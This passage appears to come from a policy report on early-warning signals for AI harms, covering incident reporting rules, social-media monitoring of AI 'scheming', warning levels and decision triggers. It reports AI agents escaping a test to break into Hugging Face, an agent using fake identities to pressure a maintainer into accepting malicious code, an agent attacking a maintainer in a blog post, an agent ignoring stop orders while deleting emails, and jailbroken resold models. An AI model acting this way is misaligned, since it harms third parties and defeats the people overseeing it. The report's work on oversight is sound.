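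The disclosure prompted the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, to demand on 9 October that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over developers. The task force said reporting was "not optional" but did not define an incident or explain what would happen to a company that did not report one. A developer could reasonably wonder whether it had to report every odd action in a test. Under California's definition, by contrast, the visa forms and the false tip would probably not count, because they caused no death or injury and posed no obvious risk of catastrophe.

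### Near misses and safe harbour

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, proposes to close some of these gaps. GovAI notes that California officials judged that even the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. The brief proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Mandatory reporting would then be much more likely to cover the visa forms.

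Near misses matter for early warning because they are the only incidents that can be reported before any harm occurs. But a company has little reason to look for them if each one could lead to a fine or a lawsuit. GovAI therefore suggests trials of a "safe harbour", which would protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Its other proposals include independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to its operator, and rules on which data developers must keep. Developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that they had fixed it and share the lessons across the industry.

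The main objection to wider reporting is the burden, which Sidhu and colleagues warn could strain both companies and authorities, especially if officials have to read each report. Anthropic's search for unauthorised access covered about 141,000 test transcripts. If one in 1,000 contained a near miss, that would mean 141 reports, and if each took three hours to review, one official would need about 11 weeks. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, stresses timely notice of information that the recipient can act on. A regulator would struggle to find such information among thousands of trivial reports.

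A safe harbour could make over-reporting worse, because a company might file every minor fault to protect itself. It could also shield a developer whose carelessness caused the incident. If the protection covered only regulatory fines, victims could still sue a careless developer, but companies would have less reason to report.

To ease the burden, developers could report serious incidents within days and send near misses once a month in a standard format that software can sort. Monthly reports add a delay of up to a month, but they would still have left time to act on the May visa application before August if Anthropic had found it promptly.

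### Decisions that incident reports can feed

Incident reports are especially useful to other developers, who can check their own systems for the same fault. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI's disclosure of a failure in July 2026 led Anthropic to start reviewing its own test transcripts two days later, on 23 July. The review found similar failures, and Anthropic published its findings a week after starting. The earliest break-in known at that point dated from April, and Anthropic's routine checks had missed it for about three months.

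A single well-documented report can also justify a regulator's demand for information or a formal investigation, since neither requires proof of a trend. A 15-day deadline is short compared with an investigation that will last for months, but too long for an emergency block like Malaysia's, which took eight days. For decisions that fast, a regulator needs a 24-hour report, a complaint from the public or evidence that anyone can see online.

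Thorough investigations take longer and can inform changes to testing rules. Anthropic has given the evaluator METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent inquiry into its hacking-test incidents, initially for eight weeks. Once investigators establish the causes, a regulator could require specific precautions, such as a check that a supposedly isolated test has no internet connection.

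Counts of incidents are better suited to slower decisions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident data. Legislators and budget officials can use trends too, as long as someone has separated harm from exposure and removed the composites. Trends based on press reports will probably take a year or more to become reliable.

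No regulator should relax a safeguard because a press database has few entries. The AIID lists no self-driving incidents for more than half of the months in the comparison with California, but companies reported at least one collision to the state in each of those months.

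## Online chatter

Online chatter is the fastest of the five signals, and collecting it doesn't require an AI company's permission, but nobody has checked the posts. A programmer whose coding agent has just deleted a folder can post a screenshot within minutes, while a press-based database might list the case weeks later or never.

### Posts, searches and criminal adverts

Posts on social networks and forums are the most useful kind of chatter because they can include evidence. Koltai's observation about Grok came at least seven months before regulators acted, and users complained about the GPT-4o update within days of its release.

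Search trends mostly show attention. Google publishes almost live figures on how popular a search term is relative to all searches. But a search for "deepfake" might come from a victim, a fraudster or a student. Abraham and colleagues used such searches to correct a count of incidents for the effect of publicity, which is probably a better use for them than raising alarms.

Criminal marketplaces can show which tools fraudsters want. In July 2023, a seller began advertising FraudGPT, a chatbot for writing scams, from $200 a month. An advert shows the seller expects demand, but not that the tool works. In 2025, security researchers found that two tools sold under the name WormGPT were existing models, Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, with instructions to ignore their safeguards. Buyers' complaints and changes in price are better evidence than adverts, but they take time to build up. Researchers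 can lose access if the police close a forum or its owners expel them.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

In April 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a detailed attempt to detect scheming by AI systems from posts on X. The paper defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it also counts behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, so an incident in its data may not be scheming in the full sense.

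The researchers first collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then removed the clearly irrelevant posts, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, read the text and images of the remaining posts and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Finally, software merged posts about the same event, and the researchers reviewed the larger groups.

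| Stage | Number left | Share kept from previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts kept by the first AI filter | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

A score of 3 or 4 means there is some evidence, but a mundane error is still a plausible explanation. For a 5, a transcript or screenshot must give clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and mundane explanations must be less plausible. The evidence may still be partial or the behaviour minor. A 7 should concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 requires unambiguous proof of something serious.

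Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. None scored 9, and the only one to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

### How reliable the scores are

To test the scoring, two human experts scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Nine language models then scored the same posts, and Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, at 0.77.

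This does not make the model a better judge than a human. The consensus was usually the average of the two reviewers' scores, which is less noisy than either score alone and so easier to agree with. Choosing the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also makes the winner look better than it is. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) offers some support from a different task. In a pilot that sorted incidents into five sets of categories, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between humans on all five, though only after the researchers refined its instructions.

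The low base rate is a bigger problem. The 52 posts included examples of every behaviour the researchers had identified, but only about one in 200 of the posts that reached Opus 4.6 in the full study scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in 500, about 365 of the 895 credible posts would be false alarms. A test on 52 posts is far too small to detect an error that rare.

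Merging duplicates matters because one story can account for many posts. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about an agent that deleted hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring orders to stop. The study still missed some duplicates. It counts five posts about failures of the coding tool Replit as five incidents, but its own descriptions suggest that four of the posts cover two events, each reported twice, and that the fifth is a round-up of failures by several agents. One of the two events, the deletion of a company's live database, had made headlines in July 2025, about three months before the study period began.

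### What a 4.9-fold rise can mean

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Growing interest in the subject is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. The same model scored posts from every month, so the increase did not come from a change of scorer.

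The count may have risen because agents misbehaved more often, because people used more agents, or because users became more likely to post good evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate these explanations. Several products that act on a user's behalf came out during the five months, including OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents. Suppose people gave agents three times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, and were 1.7 times as likely to post about a failure. The count would then rise 5.1-fold even if agents misbehaved no more often per task.

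For some decisions, it hardly matters whether online reports of harm rise because agents behave worse or because people use them more. If agents delete five times as many files because people use them five times as much, the damage has still grown fivefold. The rise is a false alarm only if people are posting more about harm that hasn't increased. But an official who wants to know whether a particular model has become less safe also needs to know how much it is used, and the developer's logs are the best source for that.

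### The observatory's later counts

CLTR now runs this kind of monitoring continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported the July figures, though its headline, while accurate, gave little context. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the observatory's 28 August report, gives the exact counts. The table shows them alongside the April study.

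| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| Peak in March 2026 | – | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The count nearly doubled in July, but this only returned it to about its March level. The 30 days to 7 August set a record, with 23 more incidents than the 315 that 30 days at March's peak rate would have produced. Random variation alone could easily account for that difference.

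People probably did not halve their use of agents between March and June, so the fall before July suggests that either the agents behaved better or users posted less about their failures. Publicity may then have helped push the count up again. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI disclosed a failure on 21 July, so people had a new reason to look for similar behaviour on 18 of the 30 record days. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol that month, so agents' behaviour may really have changed.

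The observatory believes it undercounts cases. Most of the people who posted this year's cases were software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). A nurse who saw an agent alter a patient's record would probably not post a screenshot on X, and her employer would probably forbid it.

The OECD's AIM also recorded the July count itself as an incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, based on press coverage of the observatory's figures. The entry's AI-written explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, although the observatory had stressed that most of its cases caused no significant harm.

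### Minutes in principle, months in practice

Software can collect a post within minutes, and a language model can score it in seconds. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that an emergency may require this speed and that even mandatory reporting can be too slow.

One analyst could handle the daily checking. During the study period, an average of about 22,300 posts a day matched the search, 1,200 passed the first filter and six scored 5 or more. If each of those six took half an hour to check, the work would take three hours a day, or just under six hours at the record rate of 11.3 incidents a day.

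The published results have been far slower. By the time the study came out in April, its earliest incidents were about six months old and its latest at least 19 days old. The observatory published its July count 28 to 58 days after the incidents, about as late as Anthropic's Economic Index. An agency that wants a fast signal therefore needs the daily list of new cases, because the reports arrive too late for most urgent decisions.

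### Lessons from public health

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels in the United States from people's searches. Its estimates were about a day old, while official figures from doctors' reports took one to two weeks. It underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, but at the peak in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate was about twice the official figure.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that Google Flu Trends' estimates of flu levels were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. Official data that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current levels. One likely cause of the overestimates was that Google had begun suggesting extra search terms and possible diagnoses, which changed what people searched for. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

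Combining the search data with the delayed official data worked better than using either alone, because the official data showed how far the search data had drifted. Online chatter about AI has no comparable series to check it against yet. Mandatory incident reports could become one if authorities combined and published them.

WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017, tested whether posts on Twitter and Facebook could reveal drug side effects. For most drugs, statistical searches of the posts performed poorly compared with the established database of reports from doctors and patients, and the project advised against relying on them for general monitoring. It concluded that the posts might be more useful in narrow areas, such as drug abuse and the use of medicines in pregnancy.

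Informal reports have worked much better for spotting new outbreaks. On 10 February 2003, ProMED, an email list for disease specialists, carried a doctor's question about a rumour that began in an online chat room for teachers. The rumour was that people were dying in Guangzhou and hospitals had closed. The next day China told the World Health Organization about an outbreak of some 300 cases, later identified as SARS. On 30 December 2019, ProMED asked for information about an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan after notices about it had spread on Chinese social media.

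These successes are easy to remember, and nobody keeps a similar list of the rumours that came to nothing. Still, ProMED needed only one true report and a specialist who asked about it, whereas Google Flu Trends had to estimate the level of flu correctly every week. Chatter about AI is likewise more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are.

### Fakes, campaigns and lost access

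Anyone can fake a screenshot of a web page by editing the page's text in their browser before capturing it. In January 2026, people shared screenshots that appeared to show AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, planning to communicate in private. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into three of the most viral screenshots. Two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist.

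CLTR instructs Opus 4.6 to penalise adverts, jokes and memes, which should remove careless fakes but not careful ones that look just like real reports. In June the observatory logged about five incidents a day, so planting five convincing fakes a day could have doubled its count. Spreading one story through thousands of bots would raise the count much less, because the April study's method merges posts about the same event. The faker would need a new story each time, but a language model can write those easily.

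Changes in popular wording can distort the count even when nobody is trying to deceive. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) complained in September about months of talk of "rogue" agents, calling the word good for headlines but misleading. If users start describing an old problem with a new word, a keyword search may miss their posts. If the search already includes the new word when it becomes popular, it will return more posts about the same behaviour.

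The platforms can also cut off the data. X ended free access for outside software in 2023, and many academic projects stopped as a result. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. X's owner sells Grok, so it has an interest in who can collect posts about Grok's failures. A signal that depends on X alone scores 0 for supply on the scoring sheet. Adding Reddit and GitHub would make the signal less vulnerable to a cutoff, as well as more representative.

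### Checking a post

A few checks can turn a post into reasonable evidence, at the cost of some of its speed. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | What it can show | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Open the shared chat link | The conversation took place | Minutes |
| Repeat the request | Other users can get the same behaviour | Minutes to hours |
| Contact the poster | The full log and any earlier instructions | Hours to days, if they reply |
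| Ask the developer | Whether its own logs agree | Days |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that shared chat links, unlike screenshots, cannot be faked. A genuine conversation can still mislead, because ChatGPT's shared links leave out the user's custom instructions, which might have told the chatbot to misbehave. Many of the study's incidents involved coding agents that run on a user's own computer, and these often produce no link. Repeating the request may not confirm an incident either, because a model may misbehave only once in a hundred attempts.

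An analyst who opened the link, repeated the request and gave the poster a day to reply would add about two days to the latency. The data would still arrive sooner than most legal deadlines for incident reports require.

### When a post is enough to act on

If a letter to a developer about an online post costs £2,000 in staff time and could prevent £50,000 of damage, it is worth sending whenever the post has more than a 4 per cent chance of being right. A regulator can use a credible post to request logs or open an inquiry, and AISI could use one to design a quick test. Developers can act sooner, because they can check a complaint against their own records the same day and roll back an update if the records confirm it.

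Chatter can also change the general alert level. In the scale proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, level 1 means that signs of loss of control have appeared only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. One verified post is enough to justify moving from level 1 to level 2, even if the monthly count is unreliable.

Eastern Eye reports that researchers want AI companies to be required to monitor and report serious loss-of-control incidents, and want governments to have emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. The posts are a good argument for mandatory reporting because they show failures in ordinary use that other databases mostly miss, but they are a weak basis for using the emergency powers. A story that one person made up could lead a government to cut off millions of people. A government should get the developer's logs before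 restricting a service, unless the harm is visible to everyone, as it was with Grok's images.

Penalties require proof of what a particular system did and who was responsible, which a screenshot rarely provides. Legislators can cite verified cases as examples of what a law should prevent, but they should not base a rule meant to last for years on a count that halved between March and June and nearly doubled in July.

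## Matching each decision to a signal

No signal suits every decision, so a team has to match them one decision at a time. The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate the warning window for the harm, then subtract the decision time and the effect time. The remainder is the longest latency the data can have.
2. Rule out every signal whose worst-case latency is longer than that.
3. From the signals that remain, choose the most reliable one. Its precision should exceed *C*/*H*, the cost of the step divided by the harm it would prevent.
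4. If no signal remains, change the system before the next event.

A team that chose signals for reliability first would tend to use well-investigated incident reports for everything, and these would arrive too late for any decision that has to be made within days. Choosing the fastest signal is also a mistake. If a decision can wait 12 days for data, a sound signal that takes 10 days is usually better than a poor one that takes 2, unless the harm grows quickly while the team waits.

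The kind of harm affects which signal to use. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures mainly on what models have shown they can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They think help for workers can usually wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible.

The table applies the procedure to the five signals and four groups of decisions.

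| Signal | Hours to days (stop a test, block an account, roll back an update) | Days to weeks (hold a release, block a service) | Weeks to months (investigate, restrict a model) | Years (laws, treaties, export controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and investment | No: company filings take 40 days or more | Partly: a two-week notice can prompt tests | Partly: helps plan staffing, but shows no misconduct | Yes: large, steady trends stand out from the noise |
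| Evaluation results | Partly: an automatic test can stop a run, but most tests take days | Yes: the developer can have results before release | Yes: a dangerous result can justify restrictions | Partly: tests often saturate within two years |
| Usage telemetry | Yes, for developers: filters work in seconds | Partly: regulators need a private warning, because publication takes 40 days or more | Yes: shows which uses to investigate | Yes: measures exposure, if the method stays the same |
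| Incident reports | Partly: only a 24-hour report is fast enough | Partly: one report lets other developers check their systems | Yes: one well-documented case can justify an investigation | Yes: trends are useful after correction for exposure |
| Online chatter | Partly: developers can check complaints against their logs the same day | Partly: justifies a block only if everyone can see the harm | Partly: provides leads but little proof | No: counts swing with publicity |

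Only developers have a good signal for decisions that must be made within hours. A regulator that has to act within days depends on a developer's private warning or on harm that anyone can see online.

### When the decision is the slow part

If decision time and effect time together exceed the warning window, even instant data will arrive too late to prevent most of the harm. Faster data also help little when latency is a small part of the total delay.

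An early warning project for herding communities in the Doolo zone of Ethiopia had this problem. According to *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*, staff verified 81 per cent of signals within 24 hours. But within 48 hours they had assessed the risk of only 38 per cent of the events that communities reported, and the median time from report to response was nine days. Instant verification would usually have saved a day at most. The project would have gained more from faster risk assessments or a response team that was ready to leave.

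Before paying for faster data, a team should therefore write down the dates of a few past cases and find the longest delay.

### When no signal fits

If the data arrive too late, the organisation that holds them can publish them sooner, or the team can set the alarm to trigger earlier and accept more false alarms.

If the decision is what causes the delay, officials can agree on a trigger in advance or delegate authority, for example by letting a duty officer take a step that would normally need a minister's approval. Delegation is safer when the officer's powers are narrow and expire quickly. Decision-makers can also use a faster, noisier signal if they take a reversible interim step, because such a step needs less proof.

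Preparation can shorten the effect time too. For disease outbreaks, the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) recommends giving districts money in advance, or letting local officials use emergency budgets without waiting days for approval. An AI regulator could similarly contract an outside evaluator and draft a demand for a developer's logs before it needs either.

### Two-stage alarms

A second test can make a noisy signal reliable enough to use. In the earlier example, a developer's scan flagged 95 of 100 fraudsters along with 1,998 honest customers, a precision of about 4.5 per cent.

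Suppose the developer then runs a different test on the flagged accounts, also with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. If the two tests make their errors independently, the second test flags about 90 of the 95 fraudsters and about 40 of the 1,998 honest customers. Precision rises to 90 out of 130, or about 69 per cent. But the two tests together miss about ten of the 100 fraudsters, compared with five for the first test alone.

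The improvement depends heavily on the two tests making errors independently. Suppose some honest customers use slang that both tests misread, so the new test wrongly confirms all of them. The table shows what happens as these customers make up more of the scan's false alarms, with everything else unchanged.

| Share of the scan's false alarms that both tests misread | Honest customers still flagged | Precision |
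|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 69% |
| 1% | 60 | 60% |
| 10% | 236 | 28% |
| 50% | 1,019 | 8% |
| All | 1,998 | 4% |

If the tests share even a tenth of their false alarms, most of the benefit disappears. Reports that repeat one another have the same weakness, because a post, a news story and a database entry may all come from one person's screenshot. The developer's log of the conversation would be a more independent check.

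A team also needs to account for the delay the new test adds. If the test starts only after the scan raises an alarm, its full duration is added to the latency. If both run all the time, the alarm comes only once the slower one has produced its result. Confirming a post with quarterly statistics, for example, could add three months.

A quick second test can save time overall. One person would need about six months to check every account the scan flags, but about eight working days to check the 130 that remain after the second test. When even a quick test would take too long, the developer can take a reversible step after the scan, such as limiting an account, and close the account only after confirmation.

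### A fast example: voice-clone fraud

In this invented example, a gang phones people using cloned voices of their relatives. The decision is whether a regulator should make banks hold large transfers to new payees for 24 hours. The example assumes the following:

- The gang starts on day 0, steals £1 million a day for 30 days and then stops.
- The hold prevents all of these thefts while it is in force, and costs customers £100,000 a day in inconvenience.
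- The regulator normally takes ten days to decide, and the banks need five days to comply.
- Victims' reports reach the regulator after 15 days.
- Many people recognise the fake voice and hang up. Banks count these near misses every day, and a control chart detects the rise after five days. One in three such alarms is real.
- Posts on social media reveal the fraud after three days, including checks, but only one in 20 such alarms is real.

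Half of the money is gone by day 15, so the warning window is 15 days. The normal decision time and effect time also add up to 15 days, which leaves no time for latency.

The regulator could instead agree on a trigger in advance. When the near-miss chart raises an alarm, a duty officer must order the hold within a day. If the banks have already installed the software, they need only two days to comply.

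| Arrangement | Latency | Decision time | Effect time | Hold starts | Theft prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' reports, normal decision | 15 days | 10 days | 5 days | Day 30 | None |
| Near misses, normal decision | 5 days | 10 days | 5 days | Day 20 | £10 million |
| Instant data, normal decision | 0 days | 10 days | 5 days | Day 15 | £15 million |
| Near misses, agreed trigger | 5 days | 1 day | 2 days | Day 8 | £22 million |

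Replacing the near-miss count with instant data would save another £5 million, whereas keeping the count and speeding up the response would save another £12 million.

With the trigger in place, data can take up to 12 days to arrive, so the posts would also be fast enough. But a two-week hold costs £1.4 million and would prevent £14 million of theft, so it is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 10 per cent chance of being real. The near-miss chart meets that threshold, but the posts do not. Logs from companies that sell voice cloning might be faster than either, but they would miss a gang that ran an open model.

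The hold should expire after two weeks, on day 22. By then the regulator will have victims' reports covering the first week of thefts, which are much better evidence for deciding whether to renew the hold.

The result depends on how long the gang keeps stealing. If it stopped after ten days, the window would be five days, and a hold that began on day 8 would prevent only £2 million of the £10 million in thefts. The banks would then need a hold that started automatically, without an order from the regulator.

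### A slow example: entry-level office jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by two American organisations, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs.

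The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. They cautioned that AI might not explain the whole gap, because interest rates had risen and companies had hired more people than usual during the pandemic.

The fall averages roughly 16,000 jobs a month, or 0.05 per cent of about 32 million. A change that small is easy to miss in monthly figures, and nobody in April 2023 could have known that a long decline was beginning.

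Suppose a government is deciding whether to subsidise employers who hire young people for office jobs. The example assumes the following:

- The first detectable sign was the start of the decline in April 2023.
- Most people who miss out on a first office job can still recover if they find one within five years. The warning window therefore closes in April 2028.
- The government needs a year to agree on the subsidy and another year to sign up employers.

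Subtracting 24 months from 60 leaves 36, so the data had to arrive by April 2026. The Burning Glass report came 43 months after the decline began, seven months too late.

Payroll records would have been fast enough. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American provider of payroll software. After allowing for shocks to particular firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The study is dated 13 November 2025, about six weeks after its data ended and five months before the deadline in this example.

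None of the five AI signals counts jobs, but usage telemetry can suggest which occupations to watch. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used it this way, combining data from the Anthropic Economic Index with figures for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in occupations with high AI use, but no detectable effect on employment.

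Both studies may be right, because a fall among people in their early twenties could be too small to see in an average for a whole occupation. But their disagreement is a good reason not to start with a permanent subsidy. If high interest rates caused most of the fall, hiring should recover when rates come down, and a permanent subsidy would waste money. A two-year pilot, begun after the payroll study, would have helped some young workers while researchers gathered better evidence.

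Job adverts might give an even earlier signal, since employers usually advertise before they hire. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts in industries with widespread AI use was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the economy, the share had hardly changed.

The assumed length of the warning window matters a great deal. With a four-year window, the data would have had to arrive by April 2025, and both the payroll study and the Burning Glass report would have been too late. Governments could make up for the delay by preparing their response in advance. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, so governments need to build them before jobs disappear. If a subsidy scheme already existed and needed only five months to approve and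 start, even the Burning Glass report would have arrived in time for the four-year window.

### Warning levels

A warning scale combines several signals into one number that busy officials can understand. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues modelled their scale, which covers only loss of control, partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels and the American military's DEFCON scale.

| Level | Main criteria |
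|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents in different settings, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
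| 5, emergency | Control measures have failed and harm is occurring at scale |

On 6 August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology assessed recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI as Level 2. It considered the AISI case the most worrying. During a cyber test with internet access, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

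The Institute identified three indicators in that case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The February scale lists three indicators in a single case under Level 4, although it is unclear whether that alone is enough. The Institute also found two indicators in the break-in at Hugging Face, which would fit Level 3. It chose Level 2 because the incidents had reached real systems and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

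A careful reader could therefore put the same events at Level 2, 3 or 4. For now the difference has little practical effect, because the scale doesn't specify who must act at each level or what they must do. If Level 3 required a government to restrict a model, developers would have a strong incentive to argue for Level 2. The criteria would then need to state which conditions are sufficient for each level, and someone other than the developers would need to apply them.

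Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that the systems may already be widely used by Level 4. Any step that takes months should therefore begin at Level 2 or 3. At Level 2, for example, a regulator could be required to request logs from the developers concerned within three days and commission an independent test within two weeks.

### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, sets deadlines for public health agencies at each step from detecting an outbreak to responding to it. They should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions, such as laboratory confirmation and treatment of patients, within seven days of notification.

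The designers started from what health systems had already achieved. According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they considered the usual incubation periods of epidemic diseases and a study of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, in which the median time was eight days for detection and three days for notification.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers Thailand from January 2024 to June 2025. The table compares their results with the 7-1-7 Alliance's January 2026 analysis.

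| Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Response in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 in five countries (Bochner and colleagues) | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, 827 with complete dates (Watakulsin and colleagues) | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| 109 vaccine-preventable outbreaks (7-1-7 Alliance) | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |
| 484 other outbreaks (7-1-7 Alliance) | – | – | 60% | 40% |

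These figures don't rank the countries fairly, because the five countries chose their own events and Thailand's total leaves out about 600 events with missing dates. But they show how easily a process with several deadlines can miss one. Thailand met each deadline in at least 73 per cent of cases but met all three in only half.

They also help show where the delay is. For vaccine-preventable outbreaks, detection and notification are usually fast enough, but the response is slow even though vaccines exist. Computer models in *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks* suggest that starting vaccination within 15 days would prevent about 80 per cent of cases in cholera outbreaks and 35 per cent in meningitis outbreaks. Better surveillance would prevent few of those cases if the vaccines still took months to arrive.

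A single set of deadlines would suit AI less well, because AI harms range from a deleted database to years of biased hiring. Regulators could still copy the method by recording the same dates for every incident and setting a target for each kind of harm. Officials in Thailand similarly asked for guidelines specific to each disease.

If agencies or companies faced penalties for missing a target, they could easily manipulate the dates. The detection date is the date of the first record, so staff could meet the one-day notification deadline by recording the event later. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* advises using the target for learning, without punishment. A regulator that also needs to enforce legal deadlines could check the dates against logs that the company cannot easily change.

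### Fixed triggers or expert judgement

The 7-1-7 target sets how fast people should respond, and a warning level shows how serious the situation is. A trigger also specifies what they must do, and people disagree about how much of the response to decide in advance.

A fixed trigger saves time and is harder to argue away when acting becomes expensive. Outsiders can also check whether the person responsible followed the rule. Thailand provides some evidence that fixed duties help. Its law requires officials to report the most dangerous diseases within three hours and investigate them within 12. For those diseases, Watakulsin and colleagues found that 95 per cent of notifications and 99 per cent of responses met the 7-1-7 deadlines, compared with 73 and 83 per cent for all events. Officials would probably hurry for a case of plague even without the law, so the law cannot explain the whole difference.

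Sarma and colleagues favour concrete triggers for reassessing a policy, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects without help. But they caution against "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response. AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone brought a dramatic change in policy. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute their significance when a model reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

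Anthropic moved away from fixed triggers in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. It removed its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

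The argument about competitors is reasonable for a long pause that binds only one company. It is much weaker for small steps, such as further tests or a notice to a regulator, and it does not apply to a trigger that the law imposes on every developer. Unclear test results are a reason to use a two-stage alarm, in which an ambiguous result leads to closer examination instead of an immediate pause. Anthropic also benefits commercially from more freedom, so its reasons deserve the same scrutiny as any other company's.

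A company can still decide to pause based on judgement, as Anthropic did when it delayed training in November. But outsiders had no rule they could use to predict that delay, and they will have no rule to cite in objecting if the company decides against the next one.

A workable compromise is to set in advance who must act, by when, and what they do by default, and to let that person depart from the default if they give written reasons. For example, if a model scored above an agreed level on a hacking test, the developer's head of security would have 24 hours to restrict access to it or explain to the regulator why that was unnecessary. Experts could still correct a false alarm, but doing nothing would no longer be the easiest choice. The developer could change the agreed level, but only for future models.

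## Testing the system on past events

A team can test a warning system with few resources by running it on old records. In this method, called back-testing, the team applies the system's rules to past data as if each day were today, and notes when an alarm would have gone off.

### How to run the test

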